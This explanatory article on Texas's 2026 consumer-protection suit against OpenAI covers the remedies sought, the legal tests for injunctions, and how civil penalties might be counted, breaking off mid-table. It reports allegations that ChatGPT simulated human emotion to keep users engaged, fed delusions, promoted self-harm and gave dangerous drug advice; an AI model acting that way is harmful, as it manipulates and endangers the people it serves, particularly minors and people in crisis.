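# The remedies Texas seeks against OpenAI: limits on minors, penalties and safety review of new models

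## The lawsuit and the orders Texas asks for

On 23 October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, brought the case in the district court of Collin County. Texas accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing its dangers. The state is asking for money and for court orders that would bar minors in Texas from using ChatGPT and keep new OpenAI models from Texans until an outside evaluator has approved them.

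A model is the trained program that generates the answers, and ChatGPT is the product built around it. OpenAI adds newer models to ChatGPT over time, so a rule about new models would govern future models as well as what OpenAI sells now.

Each American state has an attorney general, its chief lawyer, who in Texas is elected by voters. The office can sue a business in the state's name under consumer laws without waiting for an injured customer to come forward. Paxton's petition, as Texas courts call the document that opens a lawsuit, runs to 67 pages and names six OpenAI entities and Altman as defendants, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026). The petition presents Texas's allegations rather than a court's findings, and a court may grant, narrow or refuse any of the orders Texas requests.

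Texas brings two legal claims. The first is under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer protection statute. The second is under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act), which sets duties for some online services that minors use.

### What Texas alleges

Under the DTPA count, Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers, passed off an unreliable product as reliable, promoted self-harm while claiming the product was safe, and made the chatbot simulate human emotion to win users' trust and keep them talking. The SCOPE Act count concerns children's accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), a news report that quotes the petition at length, Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and that the paid version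 asks for an age but never verifies it. Texas also alleges that OpenAI does not identify children's parents or give verified parents the tools the statute requires, such as a way to limit the sale of their child's personal information. The state attributes the rise in OpenAI's value, from about $17 billion to over $1.4 trillion in four years, to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users".

To show actual injuries, Texas relies mostly on lawsuits that other people have already filed. A Texas teenager died in 2025 after, on the state's account, ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. A Florida State University student asked ChatGPT questions before a shooting that killed two people and injured six. Texas also cites the killing of nine people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by someone who had talked with ChatGPT at length. For the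 first two cases, it cites complaints by the teenager's parents and a victim's widow, so for now the state's allegations rest on those of other plaintiffs. As evidence of exposure, the state cites a finding by Common Sense Media, an organisation that rates media for families, that one in three teenagers uses AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. That figure indicates how many young people could be harmed but doesn't show that any have been.

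### The orders on ChatGPT and on new models

Most of what Texas wants would require an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A temporary injunction lasts until trial, and a permanent one is part of the final judgment. A company that disobeys either can be punished for contempt of court, including with fines. Texas asks for both, so if a judge agreed, some of these terms could bind OpenAI long before a jury heard any evidence.

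Texas asks the court to forbid the defendants from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas. Press accounts of the petition mention no exception for a child whose parent consents. The request is slightly at odds with the second count, in which Texas faults OpenAI for not giving parents the means to supervise a child's account, because the order would leave no child's account to supervise.

**Age verification.** Texas also wants OpenAI to adopt adequate mechanisms for verifying age, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI cannot enforce the bar on minors without knowing which users are minors. Methods of finding out, known collectively as age assurance, range from asking users for their birth date to estimating age from behaviour to checking an identity document. Texas complains that OpenAI takes users' word for their age, so it presumably wants a stricter method. Adults would have to go through the check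 as well, whatever the method.

**Limits on certain responses.** Texas wants ChatGPT to stop giving users tips on suicide, eating disorders and how to commit violence, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). On Smalley's account, this covers users generally, not only children. Much would depend on how a judge worded the order. ChatGPT composes each reply afresh, so OpenAI can make bad replies rarer but can't guarantee that none will appear. An order forbidding every such reply would put the company in breach at the first failure, whereas OpenAI could comply with an order to install particular filters or test for particular failures. Who is asking also matters, because a nurse who wants to know the warning signs of anorexia and a teenager who wants to hide the illness may type similar questions.

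Texas asks the court to restrict features that it says can encourage compulsive use of ChatGPT. The request follows from the allegation about simulated emotion, because the state argues that OpenAI designed the product to hold attention. It is the vaguest of the reported requests. A judge would need to know which features to restrict, and a chatbot's warm tone is harder to switch off than a notification, for example.

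**Approval of new models.** Texas asks the court to stop OpenAI from releasing any new AI model to Texans until an independent outside evaluator, whom the court must approve, has "reviewed its safety guardrails and approved its release", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Guardrails are the training, filters, monitoring and account controls meant to stop a model from giving harmful responses.

This request, referred to here as the approval requirement, is much broader than the rest of the list. It applies to any new AI model, not only ChatGPT, and protects all Texas users, including adults. The court would approve the evaluator, and the evaluator would approve the model. On that wording, the judge would not decide whether a given model was safe enough for Texans. Smalley describes a "court-appointed expert", and other coverage uses similar shorthand. That phrase implies that the judge picks the expert,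 but approval may only mean accepting a name that Texas or OpenAI has put forward.

The request also applies only to new models. Adults in Texas could keep using the existing models, whose guardrails Texas calls inadequate, while a newer one waited for its review. That result is awkward if the newer model is safer, but less so if each new model brings new dangers, as the state seems to assume.

### The money, and the jury

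A civil penalty is money that a defendant pays to the state for breaking a statute. The statute sets the amount per violation, and the defendant can owe it even if no one lost anything. Texas asks for up to $10,000 for each violation of the DTPA. Disgorgement is an order to give up gains made through unlawful conduct. Both differ from damages, which compensate people for their losses.

Penalties, disgorgement and damages can differ widely for the same conduct. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 subscriptions at $20 each by making a false promise. If a court treated each sale as one violation, the penalty could reach $10 million. Disgorgement could not exceed the $20,000 the firm took in, and might be less if the court deducted the firm's costs. The customers' damages would depend on how much they lost because of the false promise, which might be very little. For a product with as many users as ChatGPT,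 the $10,000 figure is of little use for estimating the total penalty until someone decides what counts as one violation.

The reports differ on how much Texas wants OpenAI to disgorge. Bot Mutiny describes disgorgement of the defendants' assets, while Radar Digital describes the return of gains from unlawful practices. The second is closer to the usual meaning of disgorgement and is a far smaller demand for a company worth over a trillion dollars. Texas also asks OpenAI to pay the state's attorneys' fees.

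Texas states in its petition that it seeks monetary relief of over $1,000,000. Texas procedure requires a plaintiff to place a claim in one of several brackets, and "over $1,000,000" is the highest bracket for money, so the figure is not an estimate of what the case is worth.

Texas wants some of these remedies to apply to Altman personally, which Smalley calls unusual. The state has also demanded a jury trial. Jurors would decide disputed facts, such as whether OpenAI made a particular safety claim and whether it was false. The judge would decide whether to issue an injunction and on what terms, including whether new AI models need approval before release.

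### Florida and the eight other states

Texas was the tenth state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. Florida was the first, filing in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) lists five OpenAI entities and Altman as defendants, so Texas was not the first state to target him by name. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Florida's suit rests on more legal grounds than Texas's. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that it has ten counts over more than 80 pages, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance as well as consumer protection.

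Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, nine days before Texas. They coordinated, but each sued in its own state courts. Their central accusation, much like Texas's, is that OpenAI built an agreeable chatbot to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then fed delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the technology newsletter Platformer, compares these cases with the states' litigation against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, where the same consumer protection approach won $942 million. It also notes that a much larger group, 42 attorneys general, joined the 2023 action against Meta.

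The demands compare as follows.

| | Texas (October) | Florida (June) | The eight states (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, disgorgement, attorneys' fees | Penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, disgorgement, damages | Penalties, damages |
| Conduct | No ChatGPT for minors; age verification; limits on some responses and features | No collection of certain data from under-13s without a parent's consent, among other changes | Changes to how ChatGPT operates; stronger user protections |
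| New models | No release to Texans without an evaluator's approval | No such request reported | Some demands to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show alignment |

Florida's reported request on children is much milder than Texas's. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) describes an order on what data OpenAI may collect from children under 13. Under that order, a fifteen-year-old could still use ChatGPT and a ten-year-old could use it if a parent agreed to the data collection, while Texas would exclude both.

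The closest demand to Texas's request on new models comes from the October group. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the group's demands would hold back work on self-improving AI models until OpenAI can show that such models are aligned with human values, but it mentions no evaluator. A self-improving model helps to build better versions of itself, and alignment means roughly that a system reliably pursues what people want it to. This demand is more drastic than the Texas one in that it would stop work inside the company, before there was any product to release, but it is narrower in that OpenAI could still release an ordinary new chatbot model that did not improve itself.

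According to news reports, only Texas asks for an outside reviewer's approval before each release. One of the other nine cases may include a similar request that news summaries of a long complaint left out. If so, reporters did not treat it as the main point of that case, though it was among the first things they mentioned about the Texas case.

OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, according to Platformer. British Columbia has sued the company and Altman in federal court in San Francisco over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, reportedly sent OpenAI a formal demand for documents on safety incidents the same day the eight states filed.

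### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI had no immediate comment on the day Texas sued. It later told Smalley that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards, that governments have an important part in setting safety standards, and that it would work with Texas and other states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company". Nine days earlier, it had said nearly the same about the eight suits, while also calling its protections for different age groups industry-leading, pointing to parental controls and break reminders, and conceding that no system can be perfect. In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with tighter guardrails and parental controls.

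The phrase about one company is the closest these statements come to an argument, and it has some force. An injunction binds the parties to the case. If Texas won everything it asks for, a fifteen-year-old in Dallas would lose ChatGPT but could open a rival chatbot the same afternoon, and OpenAI's competitors could release new models in Texas without review by an evaluator. This is why safety rules for an industry normally come from a legislature. But the objection does not answer the charge, because if OpenAI deceived Texans, it is no defence that others may have done so too, and a state has to sue somebody first. The objection does apply to the approval requirement, which looks more like a licensing rule for AI than a remedy for a misleading advertisement.

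On age checks, OpenAI and Texas are partly addressing different problems. OpenAI describes parental controls, which help a child whose parent has set them up. Texas complains about children who never say they are children, or whose supposed parent nobody has checked. OpenAI can have these controls and still fail to protect those children.

### The politics

Paxton sued eleven days before the election in which he was the Republican candidate for the United States Senate. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that his campaign was backed by Elon Musk, whose AI product Grok competes with ChatGPT. Grok had drawn criticism for letting users make sexual "deepfakes" from photographs, including photographs of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation into this, but Texas had taken no action against Musk. Klibanoff also reported that the private lawyers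 representing Texas in the OpenAI case include Ashley Keller, whom Paxton's office often hires, and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment.

In the preceding year, Paxton had sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox under the same consumer protection laws. Nine other states had already sued OpenAI on similar grounds, and although most of their attorneys general are Republicans, Arizona's is not. These facts suggest the timing of the suit may not have been political, but they don't settle why Paxton sued when he did. His motives would not help a judge decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

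Paxton lost the Senate race to the Democrat James Talarico on 3 November, Cobler (2026) reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. On the same day, another Democrat, Nathan Johnson, beat the Republican Mayes Middleton in the election for attorney general. Johnson will be the first Democrat to run the office in almost 30 years, according to Klibanoff (2026) in *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*. The plaintiff is the state, not Paxton, so the suit does not lapse when he leaves office. After Johnson takes over in January 2027, he can pursue it unchanged, drop the more ambitious requests, settle, or abandon it.

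The case could well settle. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims about facial recognition. A company can also agree in a settlement to conditions that no judge has had to justify, so OpenAI could accept some form of outside review in Texas that a court would have refused to order.

### Where the case stands

As of early December 2026, there are no known reports that OpenAI has answered the lawsuit or moved it to federal court, or that a court has held a hearing or issued a ruling. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported that the case was filed in state court, and it appears to be there still. A defendant in Texas has a little over 20 days to answer after being formally served, and generally 30 days to try to move the case to federal court. If Texas served OpenAI promptly, both periods had ended by the end of November, and the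 court's file may well contain an answer that no newspaper has covered. A temporary injunction against ChatGPT would have been much harder to miss. No court has barred minors in Texas from using ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not currently need approval under this lawsuit to release a model there.

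## What a Texas court may order under the state's consumer protection law

A Collin County judge's power to grant the orders Texas seeks on how OpenAI runs ChatGPT would come mainly from two sections of the DTPA. Section 17.46 defines the unlawful conduct, and section 17.47 lets the attorney general sue over it and lets a court issue injunctions. The SCOPE Act count relies on the same sections because Texas is enforcing that law through the DTPA.

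### The statute forbids deception, not danger

Section 17.46 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* outlaws "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade. It lists 34 examples, from winding back an odometer to staging a fake closing-down sale. A few resemble what Texas alleges about ChatGPT. A seller may not claim that a product has characteristics or benefits it lacks, claim that it meets a standard it doesn't meet, or withhold known facts to get a consumer to agree to a transaction they would otherwise have refused. Consumers who sue over deception must prove one of the listed examples, but the attorney general does not have to. Judges should still take guidance from the list and from how federal courts and the Federal Trade Commission interpret the similar federal ban.

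None of the 34 examples makes it unlawful simply to sell something dangerous. A chainsaw maker that describes its saws honestly does not break the DTPA when a saw injures someone. The statute also excludes lawsuits for bodily injury, death or mental anguish, with limited exceptions for consumers. That exclusion probably doesn't stop Texas, which is suing over what OpenAI told the public, not over the injuries. But it means the deaths in the petition matter mainly as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false. Under the DTPA count, Texas has to connect each order it requests to something misleading that OpenAI said, implied or withheld.

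OpenAI could also argue that people who use the free version of ChatGPT are not consumers, because the DTPA defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services "by purchase or lease". *In re Powered by People and Robert Francis O'Rourke* (2025), a case about political fundraising, lends the argument some support. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals doubted that political donors were consumers, though it left the question open. Texas has decent answers. Section 17.46 bans deception in "trade or commerce", which the statute defines to include advertising or distributing any thing of value, and judges must read the statute liberally to protect consumers. Subscribers to the paid version are purchasers in any case.

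### What the attorney general can obtain

The consumer protection division of the attorney general's office has the power to sue. According to Fincher and Davis (2016), the legislature created this group of lawyers and investigators in 1973, along with the DTPA. District and county attorneys can bring similar suits if they notify the division first. The division can sue in any county where the defendant has done business, which helps explain why a San Francisco company is a defendant in Collin County.

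The division may sue only if it has reason to believe that someone is breaking the statute, has broken it or is about to, and that a lawsuit would be in the public interest. The public-interest condition does little to limit suits, because it depends on the division's own belief. A suit alleging that a very widely used product misleads Texans about its dangers would meet almost any reading of that condition.

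The division must also contact the company at least seven days before suing and describe the alleged conduct in general terms, except in emergencies or where it fears that the company will destroy records or avoid service. The court can still issue an injunction if the company stops the conduct after being contacted. For example, it could have barred OpenAI from rerunning the advertisements Texas complained of even if OpenAI had withdrawn them all within those seven days.

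A court may then issue orders "to restrain and prevent violations", but how much those words allow is open to argument. When a consumer sues, section 17.50 allows an order against a "failure to act" and "any other relief which the court deems proper". Section 17.47, which covers the state's suits, contains neither phrase. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Texas Legislature gave judges less power in the state's suits than in private ones, and that they can stop a company from doing something but can't make it build something. That argument is reasonable but probably wouldn't succeed in every case. "Prevent" presumably adds something to "restrain", and a judge can't stop a company from hiding a fact without making the company disclose it. But OpenAI's argument would get stronger as an order moved from stopping a deception towards redesigning a product.

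Texas does not have to post a bond to get an injunction under section 17.47. A private plaintiff seeking a temporary injunction normally must post one, which is money set aside to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. If a judge barred minors from ChatGPT for a year before trial and OpenAI then won, OpenAI would have no bond from which to recover the lost business.

### Before trial and after it

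To get a temporary injunction in Texas, a plaintiff normally has to show a recognised claim, a probable right to win on it, and a probable, imminent and irreparable injury in the meantime. The Texas Supreme Court set out that test in *Butnaru v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002). An injury is irreparable, roughly, if money paid later could not make up for it.

Texas has two ways to avoid having to prove irreparable injury. First, Texas appeals courts have held that when a statute itself authorises an injunction, the plaintiff has to meet the statute's conditions instead of the ordinary ones, and section 17.47 mentions irreparable injury only as a reason to skip the seven-day contact. The second is to rely on *State v. Hollins* (2020), in which the state sued to stop the clerk of Harris County, which includes Houston, from sending applications for postal ballots to more than two million registered voters.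 The Texas Supreme Court held that the state is irreparably harmed when it can't enforce its own laws, so it was enough for the state to show that it would probably win. That case involved a local official acting beyond his powers. It is less clear that the reasoning covers a private company, which does not exercise state authority and can pay penalties afterwards.

Under either route, a judge must still look at evidence and give reasons, as Paxton's office learned in the fundraising case. In August 2025 it used section 17.47 against Robert Francis O'Rourke, a former congressman, and his organisation, Powered by People. They were raising money for Democratic legislators who had left Texas to block a vote on new electoral districts, and the state accused them of deceiving donors. On the day the state sued, a judge in Tarrant County granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure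 that normally lasts about two weeks. The state had attached only one document to its petition, the governor's proclamation calling the legislature into session.

The Fifteenth Court of Appeals suspended the amended version of that order a month later. The Tarrant County judge had declared the fundraising deceptive, though the only question at that stage was whether the state would probably prove it. The order also did not really explain what injury would follow without it, and gave no facts to support its conclusions. The appeals judges held that an order restraining political speech must meet further requirements, including findings, backed by evidence, of imminent and irreparable harm. So the shortcuts on irreparable injury may be of little use when an order restricts protected speech. The ruling only suspended the order while the court considered the case, and political fundraising has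 stronger constitutional protection than a company's advertising. Even so, Texas could not expect to get a temporary injunction against OpenAI with only its petition, much of which repeats other plaintiffs' complaints. It would need documents, witnesses or tests of the product.

A temporary injunction is also supposed to preserve the status quo until trial. OpenAI would argue that the status quo is ChatGPT as Texans now use it, and that removing features or users would change it. But Texas courts do not protect a status quo that is itself unlawful, so this argument depends on whether Texas will probably prove a violation.

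To win a permanent injunction, Texas would have to prove at trial, by a preponderance of the evidence, that OpenAI broke the DTPA. Showing a probable right to relief would no longer be enough. Because the statute authorizes injunctions, the state would have a good argument that it need not also prove irreparable injury. The judge would still have to decide which terms the proven violation justified. If a jury found, for example, that OpenAI oversold its parental controls but told the truth about everything else, that finding would support an order about parental controls and not much more.

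Either side can appeal a temporary injunction immediately, on a faster timetable than usual. An appeal does not by itself suspend the order. Appeals from Collin County ordinarily go to a court in Dallas, but since September 2024 most civil appeals in cases brought by or against the state have gone to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals. The O'Rourke case went there, and this one very likely would too. Any further appeal would go to the Texas Supreme Court.

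### Fit and specificity

If Texas wins the right to an injunction, each term must still fit what the state has proved. In *Holubec v. Brandenberger* (2006), a dispute between neighbours over a feedlot, the appeals court in Austin applied the rule that an injunction must not forbid the lawful exercise of a defendant's rights or give a plaintiff more relief than the plaintiff has proved a right to. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Huynh v. Blanchard* (2024). Neighbours had proved that the smell from two chicken farms was a nuisance, and the trial judge had ordered the farms to stop raising chickens there. The court accepted that an injunction was justified but found this one too broad. The parallel with ChatGPT is not exact, because those neighbours were suing over the smell itself and Texas is suing over deception. If anything, this difference makes it harder for Texas to justify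 broad terms, because a company can often cure a false claim by no longer making it, while a farm has to change something physical to stop a smell.

Rule 683 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure also requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. The judge therefore could not simply order OpenAI to stop the practices described in the petition. An order to "comply with the DTPA" would fail too, because OpenAI and Texas disagree about what the DTPA requires. The rule is meant to be fair to defendants, who should be able to tell in advance what they could be punished for.

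An order that meets the two tests can be too narrow to be effective. A ban on one sentence, for example, is perfectly specific, but a copywriter can easily reword the sentence. The Texas Supreme Court wrote in *San Antonio Bar Association v. Guardian Abstract & Title Co.* (1956) that an order must be broad enough to cover the same wrong in a slightly different form. Judges therefore have some freedom in drafting, especially when a defendant has a record of evasion.

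### Four orders of increasing reach

A court could order OpenAI to stop running a specific advertisement if it found the claim in it false. According to *Texas’s lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI’s misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the petition includes screenshots of OpenAI's claims, including an introductory statement that ChatGPT was built with safety in mind and an advertisement describing protections for teenagers as built into the product. ChatGPT-6, a product of the defendant, produced that analysis, and Hetzscholdt published it on his own site. If the court found the claim about teenagers false, an order to stop making it would easily pass both tests, because OpenAI has no right to advertise falsely and the order could quote the offending words.

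The claim about building with safety in mind is harder to prove false because it describes an intention, and OpenAI could cite years of safety work, whatever its quality, as evidence of that intention. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) uses similar language, describing models designed and trained "to prioritize safety from the start". An order would have to cover such variations without stopping OpenAI from talking about safety at all. It could perhaps forbid OpenAI to advertise a particular protection that doesn't work as described.

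A court may also order OpenAI to add a warning. Such an order would require speech rather than prohibit it, but it follows closely from section 17.46, which treats withholding known facts as deception. Texas would have to prove that OpenAI knew the facts, that it withheld them to win customers, and that those customers would have stayed away had they known. The warning would then have to match the omission. If Texas proved that OpenAI knew ChatGPT gave unreliable answers about mixing drugs, the court could require a warning about drug advice, but not one saying that AI may damage critical thinking.

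A judge could easily make a required notice specific by setting its words, size and place on the screen. The Texas Legislature did much the same in one of its 34 examples, under which solicitations that look like cheques must carry a set phrase in at least 18-point type. People in distress may not read the notice, however, and that is Texas's best reason for asking for more than warnings.

An order to **remove a feature that encourages compulsive use** may have a weaker connection to deception. Bot Mutiny quotes Texas's allegation that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions". An order to stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings would address that allegation fairly directly. But a friendly tone or a memory of past conversations may bring users back every evening without deceiving them, and section 17.46 does not forbid making a product that people want to keep using.

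If Texas instead proved that OpenAI had falsely told the public that ChatGPT was not designed to maximise time spent on it, OpenAI could end the deception by changing the design or withdrawing the statement. The test of fit seems to favour letting the company choose. Texas would answer that withdrawing the statement does not help people who have already formed the habit, and that the power to "prevent" violations should cover a design that keeps the deception going. That argument is strongest where the design itself misleads, as when a chatbot claims to miss its users, and weak for a feature such as memory.

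The order would have to name the feature to be specific enough. OpenAI lets parents switch off ChatGPT's memory and set hours when a teenager can't use it, so some of the controls an order might name already exist.

An order never to give advice on suicide methods seems the easiest to sympathise with, but it is less specific than it looks because who is asking matters here too. A father locking medicines away from his suicidal son needs some of the same facts the son would. A judge could partly address this by defining the forbidden reply more closely, for example as instructions given to a user who has expressed an intention to die. That would make the order narrower and fairer, but compliance would then depend on whether the software correctly recognised the intention.

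The fit is also doubtful because, if OpenAI's offence was to describe ChatGPT as safer than it is, the closest remedy is an accurate description. Texas would need to persuade the court that no description could cure the deception, perhaps because people in crisis rely on the product regardless of the small print. It might instead argue that a chatbot that encourages self-harm while presenting itself as a caring friend commits a deceptive act in that conversation. This second argument is better because the order would then forbid repeating the violation itself. Such an order would not cover a user who asked a factual question and got a factual answer, and constitutional protection for speech would limit it further.

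### Why the word "never" matters

OpenAI can make forbidden replies rarer but can't rule them out. To illustrate what that would mean under an absolute ban, suppose Texans have 10,000 risky conversations with ChatGPT each week, and each one the model mishandles is one breach.

| Share handled correctly | Breaches a week | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 5,200 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 520 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 52 |
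| 99.9999% | 0.01 | About one every two years |

OpenAI would have a 95% chance of going a year without a breach only if it failed in no more than about one conversation in ten million, assuming failures are independent. Nobody could check that rate in advance. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a tester would need about 30 million consecutive test conversations without a failure, by the rule of thumb that the number required is about three divided by the failure rate.

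The figure of 10,000 conversations is hypothetical but not far-fetched. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a state with seven million weekly users, that would be about 10,500 people a week. Most of them would not be asking about methods, so fewer conversations than that could breach the order.

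Actual failure rates are harder to determine. In the same month, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5, then its main model, behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. These results don't show how often ChatGPT gives harmful advice, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations and a reply could fail the test by being clumsy rather than dangerous. OpenAI has since replaced that model. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes newer tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, in which a chatbot's safeguards are likely to weaken, but gives no failure rate. A Texas judge would want current figures for the model Texans use, and the state could demand them from OpenAI when the two sides exchange evidence before trial.

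A judge who accepted that perfection is impossible could instead order OpenAI to take specific measures, such as those the company listed in October 2025. These include sending conversations that show acute distress to a model better suited to handle them, alerting parents to possible signs of serious self-harm in a linked teenager's account, and treating users of uncertain age as under 18. OpenAI could comply completely with such an order. The order would also make these promises legally binding, whereas OpenAI can now drop them at any time.

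OpenAI could comply fully with this kind of order while ChatGPT still gave dangerous replies. The order would also go out of date quickly. The October 2025 list names GPT-5 Instant as the model that takes over some sensitive conversations. If a judge had copied that into an injunction at the time, OpenAI might have needed the court's permission to switch to a better model. An order that described the model's function instead of naming it would avoid this problem but be somewhat less precise.

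The judge could also set a maximum failure rate, such as one failure per 1,000 conversations in an agreed test. This limit would apply directly to the outcome Texas cares about and leave the engineering to OpenAI. About 3,000 test conversations without a failure would be enough to support a claim of meeting that rate. But the parties would have to agree on the test conversations, who grades the replies and how to stop OpenAI from training the model on the test. The order would also tolerate some replies that could help someone die. The DTPA contains no safety standard from which to derive one in 1,000 or any other number. The most defensible source for a number would be OpenAI's own advertising. If the company told Texans that ChatGPT handled such conversations correctly 99.9% of the time, a court could hold it to that or make it withdraw the claim.

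Of these options, an order that specifies measures and requires regular reports of measured failure rates looks the most likely to survive an appeal. OpenAI would know what it had to do, and Texas would learn whether the measures were working. Texas would not get the guarantee it is asking for, but no order can ensure that such a guarantee is met.

### What happens if OpenAI disobeys

Section 17.47 sets a separate penalty for breaking an injunction, of up to $10,000 per violation but "not to exceed $50,000". In the example of 100 breaches a week, the penalties would total $1 million in the first week without the cap, but OpenAI would reach the cap at the fifth breach. Once a court has awarded a penalty, it can penalise further breaches on the same terms. No court would have time to hear the case every week, but even if one did and Texas won the maximum each time, OpenAI would pay $2.6 million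 a year, which is very little for a company of its size.

Disobeying the court can lead to a smaller penalty under the statute than the original violations, because the statute caps the total penalty only for disobeying the court. If OpenAI seriously breached an order, Texas could presumably treat the new deceptions as fresh violations and seek penalties that have no overall cap.

The Texas Legislature also softened the effect of an absolute order. When deciding whether a defendant has violated an injunction, the court must consider whether the defendant maintained procedures reasonably designed to ensure compliance. Suppose a court ordered that ChatGPT never give advice on suicide methods. If OpenAI had good filters, tested them and fixed the failures it found, a judge might well decline to treat one bad reply as a violation. The provision does not guarantee that result, so OpenAI would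 still depend on the judge's discretion each time ChatGPT gave such advice.

A Texas district court can separately punish contempt of court with a fine of up to $500, up to six months in a county jail, or both. The fine is trivial for OpenAI and a company cannot be jailed, but an injunction also binds a company's officers once they know of it, so executives who ordered their staff to ignore it would risk being fined or jailed themselves. To punish past disobedience, the court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that the order was clear and that the defendant broke it wilfully. That would be easy to prove if OpenAI kept running a banned advertisement, but very hard if a model gave a forbidden answer despite the company's efforts to stop it. A judge can also jail a responsible person until the company complies, but this works only if the order names something the company is able to do.

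The district court keeps the case open after issuing the injunction, so Texas would not have to file a new lawsuit over each breach. Judges can also modify an injunction when circumstances change. If OpenAI adopted every measure in the order and ChatGPT still gave dangerous advice at a high rate, Texas could use that evidence to ask for stricter terms, which OpenAI would probably fear more than a $50,000 penalty.

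## Civil penalties, return of profits and Altman's personal liability

The $50,000 cap applies only to breaches of an injunction. For the deception itself, section 17.47 of the DTPA allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, with no limit on the total. Before 2003, the maximum was $2,000 per violation and $10,000 in total. *S.B. No. 1212* raised the maximum per violation to $20,000 and removed the cap on the total. In 2019, *An Act relating to the amount of civil penalties* lowered the maximum per violation to the present $10,000 but did not restore the cap. Workman's *H.B. No. 2705*, a 2013 bill, would have limited penalties to ten times the actual damages, but the statute contains no such limit. OpenAI's potential penalty therefore depends on how many violations a jury finds and how much it sets for each.

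### How a jury would set the amount

The "trier of fact" sets the penalty, which means the jury if there is one, and Texas has demanded one. The statute sets no minimum, but it requires jurors to consider how serious the violation was, any previous violations, the amount needed to deter future ones, the economic effect on the defendant, whether the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, and anything else that justice requires.

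Some of these factors support a large penalty against OpenAI, and others support a smaller one. A penalty that would ruin a small firm would not deter a company worth over a trillion dollars, so deterrence is a reason for a large penalty. But OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation is investors' estimate of its worth, not cash it holds, so a penalty far below that amount could still do real damage. Texas would also look for warnings that OpenAI's staff gave before the company advertised ChatGPT as safe. OpenAI would answer that knowing a product sometimes fails is different from knowing that an advertisement for it is illegal.

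The jury can add up to $250,000 if the conduct was "calculated" to take money or property from a consumer aged 65 or over. Only the $10,000 provision includes the words "per violation", so the additional penalty appears to be a single sum for the whole case, though Texas could argue for one per older consumer. Either would be hard to win here. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) describes it as a penalty for targeting the elderly, but OpenAI sells subscriptions to adults of all ages. Press accounts of the petition don't mention the additional penalty.

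Texas's stated claim of "over $1,000,000" doesn't show how much it is seeking, because it is only a bracket under Rule 47(c) of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure that would cover a claim for $2 million or $70 billion. The State of Texas (2025) used the same bracket in its petition against O'Rourke.

### What counts as one violation

The DTPA does not define "violation", but some other Texas statutes do. *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 622.202*, which covers sweepstakes, counts each prohibited statement to each recipient as a separate violation, so four prohibited statements sent to 1,000 people would make 4,000 violations. *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 20.11*, which covers consumer credit reporting, counts each day as a separate violation. OpenAI could argue that the Legislature would have written a per-recipient rule into the DTPA if it had wanted one. Texas could reply that the lack of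 a definition leaves the question to the jury. Neither inference is very strong, because the DTPA covers subjects as different as odometers and emergency-room prices, and no single unit would suit them all.

To see how much the unit matters, suppose a jury finds one claim false: that protections for teenagers are built into ChatGPT. Assume these hypothetical figures for one year: OpenAI ran three advertisements making that claim, seven million Texans used ChatGPT, 500,000 of their accounts belonged to minors, and the protections failed in 5,000 conversations with minors.

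| One violation for each | Violations | Total at $10,000 each | Total at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 3 | $30,000 | $300 |
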